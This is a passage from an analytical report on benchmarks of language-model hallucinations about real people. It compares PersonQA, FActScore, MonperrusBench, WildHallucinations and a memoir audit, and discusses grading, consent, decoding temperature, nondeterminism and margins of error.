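o1's hallucination rate was 20% in December 2024 and 16% in April 2025, while its accuracy fell from 55% to 47%. OpenAI says in the April card that comparison figures come from the latest version of each live model and may differ from those at launch. The increase in hallucination rate from o1 to o3 is therefore 17 points using the April result for o1 and 13 using the December one.

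o4-mini's score changed more. Its hallucination rate fell from 48% in April 2025 to 36.1% in August, while its accuracy stayed at 36%. An updated model that declined to answer more often could produce this pattern. But o4-mini's abstention rate on SimpleQA stayed between 1% and 2%, so it did not become more cautious in general. Outsiders cannot tell whether it became more cautious about people or whether OpenAI changed the questions or the grading.

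At least one comparison figure is probably mislabelled. The GPT-4.5 card lists a hallucination rate of 52% and an accuracy of 28% for GPT-4o. In the o1 card, those are GPT-4o-mini's scores, and GPT-4o's are 30% and 50%. The o3-mini card is also inconsistent, with GPT-4o in the text and GPT-4o-mini in the table. GPT-4.5's hallucination rate is almost two thirds lower than GPT-4o's according to the GPT-4.5 card, but only a little over one third lower if the o1 card's figure for GPT-4o is used.

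The undisclosed number of questions matters most when models' rates are close. If the models' results were independent samples, about 50 questions would be enough to distinguish a rate of 16% from one of 33%, but distinguishing 16% from 19% would take more than 1,200.

### PersonQA with browsing

The scores for o3 and gpt-oss come from models without internet access. In July 2025, OpenAI published PersonQA results for two systems that could browse the web.

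| System | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 without browsing | 59 | 33 |
| o3 with browsing | 96.6 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT agent, with browsing | 94.3 | 4.3 |

Browsing changes what PersonQA measures, so the difference between 33% and 2.4% is not a sign that o3 learned more about people. Without browsing, the score depends on what the model learned in training and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. With browsing, a model that has never encountered Varnholt's name can search for her, so the score depends on whether it finds a reliable page, picks the right person with that name and reads the page correctly.

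When nearly all answers are correct, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of the remaining errors. OpenAI found that PersonQA overstated the hallucination rate of its deep research system because some stored answers were out of date. For example, the system could correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the key listed. A model without browsing might have given the outdated answer and been marked correct.

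SimpleQA has a similar problem. ChatGPT agent got 7.9% of SimpleQA questions wrong and o3 with browsing got 4.6% wrong, but OpenAI manually reviewed answers and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading, including possible errors in Wikipedia. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so the 3.3-point gap between the two browsing systems is weak evidence about which is more accurate. The PersonQA gap is even smaller, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of the errors in PersonQA's answer key.

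### FActScore prompts in the GPT-5 card

In August 2025 OpenAI left PersonQA out of the hallucination tests in the GPT-5 system card. The tests used SimpleQA, prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations, and two public sets that ask for long answers, FActScore and LongFact. LongFact contains model-written questions about specific objects and broad concepts.

To grade the long answers, OpenAI had o3 list the relevant claims and then check them in groups of ten, with up to three web searches per claim. The results are errors per claim, so they are not comparable with PersonQA's errors per question. OpenAI charts the rates for seven models without browsing and for five of them with browsing.

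| Model | Errors on FActScore prompts without browsing (%) | With browsing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.6 | – |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9 | – |
| o3 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 37.7 | 5.1 |

The table lists the models in the same order as the bars and legends in OpenAI's charts. This order agrees with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking makes less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in both settings.

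Biographies were the hardest of the three long-answer tests for every model. Without browsing, o4-mini's error rate was 2.3% on LongFact's concepts, 9.6% on its objects and 37.7% on biographies. The gap was smaller for gpt-5-thinking, whose rates were 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7%.

Without browsing, o4-mini makes many more errors than o3, but with browsing it makes slightly fewer. This fits OpenAI's view that a small model's main disadvantage is how little it knows. When both the model and its grader can browse, the grader may miss errors. If a website wrongly says that Varnholt grew up in Aarhus, the model may repeat the claim and the grader may accept the same page as evidence.

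GPT-4o's results on biographies differ sharply from its results on PersonQA. Its error rate in biographies is less than a quarter of o3's, but in earlier cards the two models were wrong in about the same share of their PersonQA answers (38% and 36%). The tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the task could also explain much of the gap. A model writing a biography can leave out facts it is unsure of, but it can't do this when a question asks for one of them. OpenAI does not report how many claims each model made or how often it declined, so readers cannot check this explanation.

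The grading instructions also affect how abstentions count. For models without browsing, OpenAI told o3 to ignore statements such as "no reliable information is available" on the web about a person, even if they are false. A model that gives this reply instead of inventing details about the person is therefore not counted as making an error.

It is less clear how PersonQA treats obscure people. The grader can mark a claim as true, false or unsure, but it is unclear from OpenAI's description whether unsure claims count in the denominator of the error rate. If they do, an invented home town that no website mentions would lower the measured error rate, whereas FActScore's annotators would have marked it as unsupported.

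OpenAI compared a web-searching grader with human graders only on claims from the ChatGPT-style prompts, where the two agreed 75% of the time. When it inspected the disagreements, it found that the web-searching grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This much disagreement still makes small gaps uncertain, such as the one between GPT-4o's 5.6% and gpt-5-main's 6.9%, though the gap between 3.7% and 24.2% is much harder to attribute to grading.

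### What took PersonQA's place

By August 2026 OpenAI had moved further from questions about named people. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) contains neither PersonQA nor FActScore prompts. It has three other sets:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts
- conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error
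- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts

A model with web access looks for errors, and OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default model in ChatGPT, on all three sets of prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had error rates over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial prompts and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

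These prompts are closer to what people ask ChatGPT than a list of biographies is, and they cover cases where an error could do serious harm. However, OpenAI warns that it chose difficult prompts and that the rates do not represent normal use. The user-reported set may also exaggerate progress, because it consists of conversations that an earlier model failed on, and that same model would probably get some of them right if it answered again.

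Response length could affect these results too, especially the share of responses with at least one error. In the same card, OpenAI adjusts the health scores for length but describes no such adjustment for the hallucination rates.

Outsiders can check the GPT-5 card's biography test more fully than PersonQA or the 2026 tests. The FActScore names are public and OpenAI printed its grading prompts, so another team could collect new biographies and grade them the same way. An exact repetition would still need the same model versions, the same browsing tool and an unchanged web. For PersonQA, outsiders can only compare the cards, which is enough to find a mislabelled column but not a wrong answer in the answer key. The 2026 tests draw partly on users' conversations, which OpenAI has privacy reasons not to publish.

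Keeping a test private prevents other developers from training on it, which is a risk with the FActScore names, but the company that owns the test can still use the scores to choose between versions of its own model. OpenAI could keep the PersonQA questions secret and still publish how many there are, the grading instructions, and the counts of right, wrong and declined answers in each of the 18 categories. Readers could then see whether o3's additional errors were spread across all kinds of facts or concentrated in a few, such as birthdays.

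## MonperrusBench: a biography checked by the person it describes

MonperrusBench tests language models with one prompt, which asks for a biography of Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Monperrus prompted the models and counted the mistakes himself. He published the prompt, many of the false statements and the correct facts in a report dated February 2, 2026, whereas OpenAI keeps PersonQA's questions and answer key private.

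### One prompt and one answer per model

Monperrus sent every model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" through its provider's API. He set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it, collected one answer from each, and counted the incorrect facts himself.

| Incorrect facts | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 1–2 | 6 | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 |
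| 4–5 | 7 | Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 3, GPT-3.5 |
| 7–9 | 6 | GPT-4, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1, Grok 4 |
| 10 or more | 1 | gpt-oss-20b |

GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981. Grok 4 named the wrong doctoral supervisor, listed photography as a hobby and called him a Distinguished Scientist of the ACM, a computing society. Grok 3, Grok 4 and gpt-oss-20b credited him with a European Research Council award he never received. Most of the errors would look plausible to a stranger. For example, five models each invented a different name for his research group.

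Monperrus concludes from the 13 flawless answers that models can write accurate biographies. But one flawless answer is limited evidence about the model that wrote it. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with the same independent chance of being wrong, finding no errors is compatible with an error rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). For the same reason, the results do not show that Gemini 3 Pro, with four errors, is less accurate than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, with none.

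### What first-hand knowledge adds

FActScore's annotators would have marked an invented hobby as "not supported", but they would have given the same label to a real hobby that Wikipedia leaves out. Monperrus can call the claim about photography false because he knows it is not one of his interests. He could also reject DeepSeek V3.1's claim that he worked on the software tool RepairThemAll, which he attributes to his former students alone. Because he knows of nobody else with his name, he didn't have to work out which Martin Monperrus a statement described.

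However, a grader could have caught many of the errors without first-hand knowledge. According to the page *Short biography of Martin Monperrus* on his website, he received his doctorate from the University of Rennes in 2008 and his master's degree from Compiègne, and then worked in Darmstadt until 2011. That is enough to catch the wrong doctoral years, the wrong universities and the invented research posts. The page does not give his birth year, supervisor or hobbies, so his own knowledge matters most for details like these.

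A grader who knows the facts must also decide how to count errors. Monperrus gives Gemini 1.5 Flash four errors, and his lists of examples contain exactly four entries for it. Two of them are the University of Bordeaux, once as an affiliation and once as the place of his doctorate. If the model made only one claim about Bordeaux, he counted it twice. He doesn't describe a second grader or any attempt to hide which model wrote which answer, so readers can't tell how consistently he counted errors.

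The facts about him also changed while he was collecting answers, between April 17, 2025 and February 1, 2026. He became a Fellow of the engineering society IEEE on January 1, 2026, so a model that called him a Fellow before then would have been wrong. Only three of the listed models answered after that date.

The larger limitation is that the test covers one person. A model may have learned a lot about Monperrus and little about another researcher of similar standing, so the ranking could change with the subject. The report also published the correct facts online next to the errors, so future models may learn those facts in training and do better on this biography than on others. Monperrus plans to extend the benchmark to more researchers.

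### Inconsistencies in the report

Monperrus writes in the abstract that he evaluated 29 models, but his full table has 33 rows. Four of them have query dates in December 2025 or later, so he probably added them without updating the abstract. The abstract also lists the "gpt-5 family" among the models with no errors, but GPT-5.1 has two in the table. GPT-4 has eight errors in the text and seven in the table.

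These discrepancies barely change the ranking, but the omission of Qwen3-235B from the table matters more. When asked for the biography, the model replied that there was no widely recognized figure named Martin Monperrus. Monperrus considers this statement correct and the missing biography "a different kind of failure".

It is unclear whether he treated other models the same way. He lists 12 models that used the phrase "I don't have", six of which are among the 13 with no errors. Some may have written a full biography with a caveat, and others may have declined to write one. If a refusal counts as zero errors, as it does in PersonQA's hallucination rate, the ranking rewards models for refusing.

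### Why raw counts favor short answers

GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest answer and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote an answer eight times as long, with 68 bullet points, and made the most errors.

Ten errors in gpt-oss-20b's answer is equivalent to 1.25 errors in a passage as long as GPT-5 nano's. If errors occurred at random at that rate, about 29% of passages that short would contain none. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which model is more accurate per statement. But Monperrus stopped counting at "10 or more" and describes the answer as a complete fabrication. If it contained 20 errors, only 8% of the short passages would have none.

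Counting errors per claim could reverse some rankings. A model that makes one error in 10 claims has fewer errors than a model that makes four in 80, but its error rate is twice as high (10% against 5%). To calculate such rates, Monperrus would need to split every answer by the same rule and mark each claim as true, false or impossible to settle. He now publishes only the false ones. He would also need a rule for answers that contain no biography. Even then, dividing by the number of claims would not remove all of the effect of length, because longer biographies tend to include less familiar facts.

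### Model graders with a list of known errors

Monperrus also tested whether a model could do the counting for him. He collected the incorrect facts from all the biographies into one list, then gave five models the list and one biography at a time. Each model had to find the passages that contained an error from the list.

The table compares their results with his own labels. The counts are calculated from the precision and recall he reports.

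| Grader | Known errors found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 of 100 | 100 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57 of 100 | 36 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77 of 88 | 42 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81 of 88 | 32 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 of 88 | 1 | 0.93 |

The recall figures fit a total of 100 known errors for the two weakest graders and 88 for the other three, so the five were probably not tested on the same set of errors. This does not explain the size of the gap between GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the false alarms could be real errors that Monperrus missed, since only he labelled the biographies.

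Claude Opus 4.5 found more errors than Gemini 3 Pro, but using its 113 reports as the total would overstate the number of errors by 28%, while using Gemini 3 Pro's 78 would understate it by 11%. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors in its own biography of Monperrus, so a model can be good at matching text to a list of errors without knowing the correct facts.

The task is much easier than grading a new biography. Monperrus built the list of errors from the same answers that the graders then read, so it already contained every error he had found. If a new model claimed he had studied in Toulouse, a grader that followed the instructions would ignore the claim unless another model had already made it. If half the errors in a new biography were missing from the list, a grader as thorough as Gemini 3 Pro would find about 44% of the total. Monperrus acknowledges that the method cannot detect new errors.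 A list of correct facts would help, but it would have to be long enough to cover whatever a model might invent.

### Names from real conversations

Benchmarks can also get beyond encyclopedia subjects by taking names from the questions people ask chatbots. *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) uses 7,917 names of people, places, companies, products and other things, extracted from one million conversations. For 52% of the names, the web pages gathered as evidence did not include a Wikipedia page.

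They asked 15 models for a paragraph about each name and graded the answers with FActScore's method, but checked facts against up to ten pages from a Google search instead of Wikipedia. Their strict score is 1 if every atomic fact in an answer is supported and 0 if any fact is unsupported or the model abstains. They compared eight models on names with and without Wikipedia pages, and all eight had lower strict scores on names without one. Scores dropped the most for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and even two models that could search the web did worse on these names.

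Part of this drop may come from the grading. When Zhao, Goyal and colleagues checked the facts that the grader had rejected for 50 names, 19% to 27% were not mistakes by the models. They do not give separate rates for names with and without Wikipedia pages. If there is less evidence about people without pages, the grader may reject more true facts about them.

Fourteen of the 15 models also had lower factual precision on people than on geography. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on people and 94.1% on geography, and the small model Mistral 7B scored 58.9% and 84.7%. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which abstained more often than any other model. The averages leave out abstentions, which helps to explain its result.

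WildHallucinations still leaves out many private individuals because the team removed ambiguous names and discarded pages from sites that require a login, such as LinkedIn and Facebook. If a name had no usable pages left, they dropped it. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a 2025 paper on training models to hallucinate less, uses it alongside FActScore's biographies.

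*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer model. GPT-5 mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, on people and many other subjects. When Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted only 1.2%, and could neither confirm nor refute the other 30.5%. For subjects that Wikipedia did not cover but that had usable evidence on selected websites, the supported share was 57.6%. The two groups were checked against different evidence, so the gap does not prove that the model was less accurate about the second. Many claims were left undecided, so a knowledgeable grader could add a lot, at least when the subject is a living person who is willing to help.

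### Asking 303 people about themselves

For *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) recruited 303 residents of the European Union to check GPT-4o's guesses about them. The participants entered their full names in a web tool, chose which attributes to look up, and rated 45% of the top guesses as correct.

| Attribute | Top guess correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94 |
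| Native language | 77 |
| Place of birth | 38 |
| Occupation | 7 |
| Date of birth | 4 |

GPT-4o did well on attributes that a name often reveals and badly on the facts that make up most of a biography. Its accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for those who did not. Staufer and Morehouse argue that the model was not just guessing the most common value, because it also did fairly well on less common traits such as blue eyes.

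The 45% is not comparable with a factual precision score, because it depends on which attributes the participants picked and because the model, as in PersonQA, could not choose which facts to give. But the study shows that hundreds of people without public careers can grade a model's answers about themselves, if each judges only a few short answers.

### A generated memoir checked against a documented life

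In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, published in August 2026, Heather Renze examined a book about her own life that several OpenAI models wrote in 2025. It has 366 daily entries, each about 543 words long, written in the first person and built around an anecdote.

Besides Renze's name, the prompts contained a template, two example entries with real facts about her, and a quotation for the day, but not her memoirs or other writings. The models therefore had to produce a personal story every day with hardly any real ones to draw on. Monperrus's prompt, by contrast, let models choose which facts to include.

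An audit compared the main scene of each entry with her two memoirs, other writings, talks and similar records.

| Verdict | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real people or settings, but an invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records relates to the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The records show that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

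Of the 366 entries, 354 (96.7%) failed verification. Renze does not call all of these false, because a real event may be missing from her records. The contradicted entries include holidays with children she does not have and chemotherapy she never received.

Unlike Monperrus, Renze did not grade the entries about herself. Agents based on the language model Claude assigned the verdicts, and she ruled on four questions herself. One of her rulings confirmed details of her education that the audit had flagged as false in three entries. This suggests that grading by the subject can correct mistakes even when the written record is extensive.

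Two other model graders each checked a sample of 60 entries. On whether a scene was verified, the first agreed with the original audit in 95% of cases and the second in 98%. Such high agreement is easy to reach when almost no scenes pass, and the second grader reached it by rejecting all 60. The first grader confirmed only one of the three scenes in its sample that the audit had verified. The finding that most scenes lack support is therefore much more reliable than the list of the 12 that passed.

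Renze also repeated the task for 60 of the days with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 120 scenes passed. When GPT-5.4 received excerpts from her records and an instruction not to invent anything, 10 of its 60 scenes passed. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the excerpts and how much from the instruction. The graders saw only a few excerpts for each entry, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the records.

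### Consent and the publication of false claims

Errors about real people can do serious harm. Magnussen and Böhme's *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* describes how Microsoft's Bing Copilot accused a German journalist of crimes he had covered as a court reporter. Microsoft then blocked all answers about him. Magnussen and Böhme criticize this response because it can also hide his work from readers and employers. They note that European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people rights to correction and erasure, and they call for benchmarks that measure such errors. In a simple count, an invented conviction and an invented interest in photography would each add one error, even though the conviction would do more harm.

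Monperrus and Renze chose themselves as subjects, so their own consent is not in doubt. Staufer and Morehouse obtained informed consent and did not store participants' names. Only 4% of the outputs were regarded as privacy violations by the people they described, yet 72% of the participants would want language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them.

The people in WildHallucinations had no such choice, because their names came from what users typed into chatbots. The paper has no section on consent or ethics. Anyone can download the full list of names from the dataset's page, *WildHallucinations*, under a license that permits almost any use.

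Monperrus prints many of the false claims next to the correct facts, so readers can see what he counted as an error. Renze withholds the 366 entries and the 240 used in the repeat experiment, because releasing them would permanently spread unverified claims about a named person. Her paper still summarizes the 12 verified scenes and the 19 contradicted ones. For the other 335 entries, outsiders get only a date and a verdict, so they can recalculate the 96.7% but can't check whether the verdicts are right.

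## Generating the text again: temperature, repeated draws and retired models

Monperrus collected one biography from each model, and Min and colleagues collected one per person from each system. Sending the same prompts again would produce different errors in some of the answers and change the error rates. How much the rates change depends on the sampling settings, the number of people in the test and whether the provider still runs the same model.

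### One greedy answer or an average over draws

A greedy answer shows whether the model's most likely choice is right, while random draws show how often the model gets a fact right at a given temperature. In the earlier example, the model gave Varnholt's home town as Aarhus with probability 0.665 and as Odense, the correct answer, with probability 0.245. Suppose it also gives probability 0.6 to the university where she took her doctorate.

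| Fact | Greedy answer correct (%) | Random draws correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Home town | 0 | 24.5 |
| University | 100 | 60 |
| Average of the two | 50 | 42 |

Greedy decoding always picks the model's most likely choice, so it always gives a right answer that has a 60% chance of being drawn, and never gives one that has a 24.5% chance if a wrong answer is more likely. It should therefore score higher than random draws on famous people, for whom the model's most likely choice is usually right. On little-known people, this advantage may disappear or reverse.

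Greedy decoding is a reasonable choice for comparing what two models have learned, but measuring how many errors users encounter requires random draws at the temperature the service uses. Amatya and colleagues used greedy decoding for all five training methods they compared. This removed random variation between draws from the comparison, although the methods could rank differently at a chat service's settings.

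With repeated draws, a model may also abstain on only some of the draws for the same person. For example, it might decline to write about Varnholt in eight draws out of ten and invent a biography in the other two. If the researcher pools all the biographies, Varnholt accounts for two texts and a famous person for ten, so famous people count for more in the average. Averaging each person's scores first, and then averaging across people, avoids this.

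### Experiments that varied the sampling

The experiments below all used other kinds of text, so they are indirect evidence about biographies. In the closest one, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, had models continue a sentence on a subject covered by Wikipedia. They varied top-p sampling rather than temperature. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely words, keeping just enough of them for their combined probability to reach $p$. With $p$ at 0.9, the model in the example could still choose Aarhus or Odense, which together have a probability of 0.91, but not Aalborg.

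Lee and colleagues measured the share of names, dates and similar items that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. For their largest model, with 530 billion parameters, this share was 20.9% with greedy decoding and 33.3% with top-p sampling at 0.9. The gap was 12 to 15 points at all five model sizes they tested.

However, the greedy text often got stuck repeating itself. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed factual-nucleus sampling, which starts each sentence with a high $p$ and lowers it with every token. For token $t$ of a sentence,

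$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\ p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

With $p$ and $\lambda$ at 0.9 and the floor $\omega$ at 0.3, the value falls from 0.9 to 0.81 at the second token and reaches the floor at the twelfth. The idea is that a sentence can start in many ways without being wrong, but only a few ways of finishing it are true. For example, "Samuel Witwer's father is" contains no error until the model adds "a Lutheran minister".

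| Decoding in the 1.3-billion-parameter model | Names and dates not in the article (%) | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9 | 33.1 |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1 | 7.1 |
| Top-p sampling at 0.9 | 52.4 | 0.2 |

Factual-nucleus sampling removed most of the extra errors and most of the repetition, but it cannot correct an error the model has learned. With $p$ at 0.3, the model in the example would generate Aarhus every time. The size of the effect may also differ in current chat models, because Lee and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Part of greedy decoding's advantage may come from repetition, since a model that repeats one safe sentence does not reach facts it is more likely to get wrong.

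Later experiments that varied temperature itself found smaller effects over the usual range. For *DAHL*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) asked biomedical questions and scored the answers by atomic facts, as FActScore does. They ran four open models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, using a tenth of their 8,573 questions. Their text reports no consistent trend across the models, but their chart caption says accuracy declines slightly as temperature rises, with the best scores between 0.1 and 0.3. A small decline partly hidden by noise would fit both descriptions. Their scoring could also understate the harm from higher temperatures, because it excludes any answer containing a statement the grader could not judge, and higher temperatures may produce more of these.

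*HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern in conversations. The hallucination rate stayed roughly level at low temperatures, then rose steeply at higher ones. But the models received the relevant facts with each conversation, so the test measured faithfulness to a source more than memory.

The softmax formula can produce this pattern. Suppose the correct word has a score 10 points above each of 1,000 wrong words.

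| Temperature | Chance of a wrong word (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 56 |
| 2.0 | 87 |

As temperature rises, each wrong word remains unlikely, but there are so many that their combined probability eventually exceeds that of the correct word. An experiment that stops at a temperature of 1.0 could miss most of the resulting rise in errors. If the gap between the scores of the correct and wrong words were smaller, errors would rise at a lower temperature, so this may happen earlier for obscure people than for famous ones.

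Evidence from question answering is mixed on whether temperature affects accuracy. *MemoReason* (2026) tests how a model's stored knowledge affects its reasoning about a supplied context. On the benchmark's factual questions, OLMo-3 7B's accuracy was 69.7% at temperature 0, 69.4% at 0.5 and 68.8% at 1.0, with margins of error of more than two points. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that higher temperatures reduce accuracy and certainty whatever the model's size, and contrasts this with a 2024 study by Renze and Guven that found no significant effect. The 2025 paper also found only a weak link between a model's initial uncertainty about an answer and the temperature at which the answer broke down. A researcher therefore can't reliably predict from one low-temperature run which answers will fail at a higher temperature.

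Further training may make a model less sensitive to temperature. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) compared using the best temperature for each task with using a single temperature for all tasks. With the single temperature, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored about 12 points lower and the chat version about 4 points lower. Seo and colleagues tested base models, so their results may not apply to chat models.

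Temperature can also change the scores of error detectors. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to trivia questions at several temperatures, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each temperature. All the detectors they compared did better on answers from higher temperatures, which suggests that the additional errors were easier to recognize. A detector tested on text from temperature 1 may therefore do worse on text from temperature 0.1.

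A direct test on biographies would be simple. A researcher could draw several biographies of each of the 183 people in FActScore at four or five temperatures and grade them all the same way. Separate results for each level of fame would show whether errors about little-known people increase at lower temperatures.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

Greedy decoding makes no random choices, but its output can still vary. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines wants large language models to give consistent answers every time* shows DeepSeek 3.1 giving different answers to the same question at temperature 0.

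One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds up a huge number of terms for every word it generates.

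The order of these additions can depend on other people's requests, because providers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect how the software divides up the calculation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main reason that commercial services give varying answers. The post, as quoted by Willison (2025), says batch size changes unpredictably with server load. The company also released code that keeps the calculation the same for any batch size, and got identical results when it used the code to run the open model Qwen3-8B. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can use such code, but customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to do so.

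*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect on mathematics and programming problems. When the batch size changed, the probability of the most likely token varied with a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.005 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. In FP16, which keeps more digits, it was below 0.001.

Such small changes alter greedy output only when two candidates are almost tied. If Aarhus has a probability of 0.334 and Odense 0.332, a shift of 0.003 can reverse their order. If "footballer" has a probability of 0.9 after "Lionel Messi is a", the same shift does not change the output. Near-ties should be more common in biographies of little-known people, so greedy output is probably less stable for them. Once a word changes, the model continues from the new word, so the rest of the text may also differ.

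Rounding also matters at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation in probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant variation in those between 0.2 and 0.8, with similar amounts across the models it tested. If the probabilities shift, the same random number can select a different word, so fixing the random seed (the number that starts the random sequence) does not guarantee the same draw.

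A biography's wording can change without affecting its score, as when "that" replaces "the" and every fact stays the same. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. Those figures don't translate directly to biographies, where many individual facts can change with little effect on an average over thousands.

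Repeatability is harder to check with biographies than with multiple-choice tests. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice questions because each answer is a single letter, which makes checking whether two answers match trivial. Two biographies can make the same claims even if nearly every sentence differs, so a researcher should compare their claims and scores as well as their wording. This requires a grader that gives consistent results, but even the program that extracts the claims can produce different lists from the same text.

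Providers can also change the model, which may be why o1's PersonQA scores differ between OpenAI's system cards. Researchers can't tell whether a difference comes from rounding or from such an update unless the provider offers a fixed, dated version.

### Models without a temperature setting

Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, don't let users set the temperature. Monperrus set it to 0 only where he could, so his ranking may mix greedy answers with random draws. Reasoning models may also be especially sensitive to rounding. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

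The practical solution is to collect several answers for each name at the provider's fixed setting and report their average and spread. The other models should also run at their default settings, at least in an additional test, so that the comparison reflects normal use. The report should also state any setting for the amount of reasoning, because it can change the answer.

Repeated draws would make MonperrusBench considerably more informative. If a model averages two errors per biography and the errors are independent, the mean over ten biographies would have a standard error of about 0.45, small enough to distinguish the model from one that averages five.

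### A margin of error for 157 biographies

ChatGPT answered 157 of FActScore's 183 prompts, with about 35 facts per biography and a factual precision of 58%. Papers such as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) quote this percentage without a margin of error. The margin depends on whether one treats facts or people as the independent unit.

There are about 5,495 facts in total. If each were independent, the 95% margin would be

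$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{5495}} = 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points. But facts about the same person tend to be right or wrong together, as with the claims in FactualBio.

Treating each person as one observation avoids this problem. Assume that factual precision varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin is then

$$1.96 \times \frac{25}{\sqrt{157}} = 3.9 \text{ points}$$

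The interval runs from about 54% to 62%, instead of 57% to 59%. The 5,495 facts provide about as much information as 610 independent ones, or four per person. The margin would be 2.3 points with a standard deviation of 15 points, and 5.5 with a standard deviation of 35. Min and colleagues drew equal numbers of people from set levels of fame, so accounting for these levels would make the margin somewhat smaller.

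*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* pools all pairs of a biography and a collected fact into one average, so a computer scientist with 20 facts counts twice as much as one with 10. Pooling is legitimate, but a margin of error should still account for pairs about the same scientist being related.

Comparing two models that write about the same people requires a different calculation, because both will usually do worse on the obscure names. Suppose each model's precision has a standard deviation of 25 points and their scores on the same person have a correlation of 0.7. The margin for the difference is about 3.0 points if the calculation compares the models person by person, and 5.5 if it treats them as separate samples.

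Amatya and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a paired bootstrap. They repeatedly resampled the people in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between two models each time. With 490 biography prompts and 10,000 samples, a drop in precision from 35.1% to 28.1% was statistically significant, but drops of about one point were not. The bootstrap estimates how much the result depends on the choice of people. It does not include the effect of generating new text or of training the models again, and Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once.

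### When more draws help

Variation in scores comes partly from differences between people and partly from differences between draws about the same person. With $\sigma_b$ for the standard deviation between people, $\sigma_w$ for the standard deviation between draws, $n$ for the number of people and $k$ for the number of draws per person, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 / k}{n}}$$

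More draws reduce only the second term. The table shows two invented cases in which a single draw has an overall standard deviation of 25 points. In the first, the standard deviation is 24 points between people and 7 between draws. In the second, it is 15 between people and 20 between draws.

| Test | Biographies | Margin when people differ more (points) | Margin when draws differ more (points) |
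|---|---|---|---|
| 157 people, 1 draw each | 157 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 157 people, 2 draws each | 314 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
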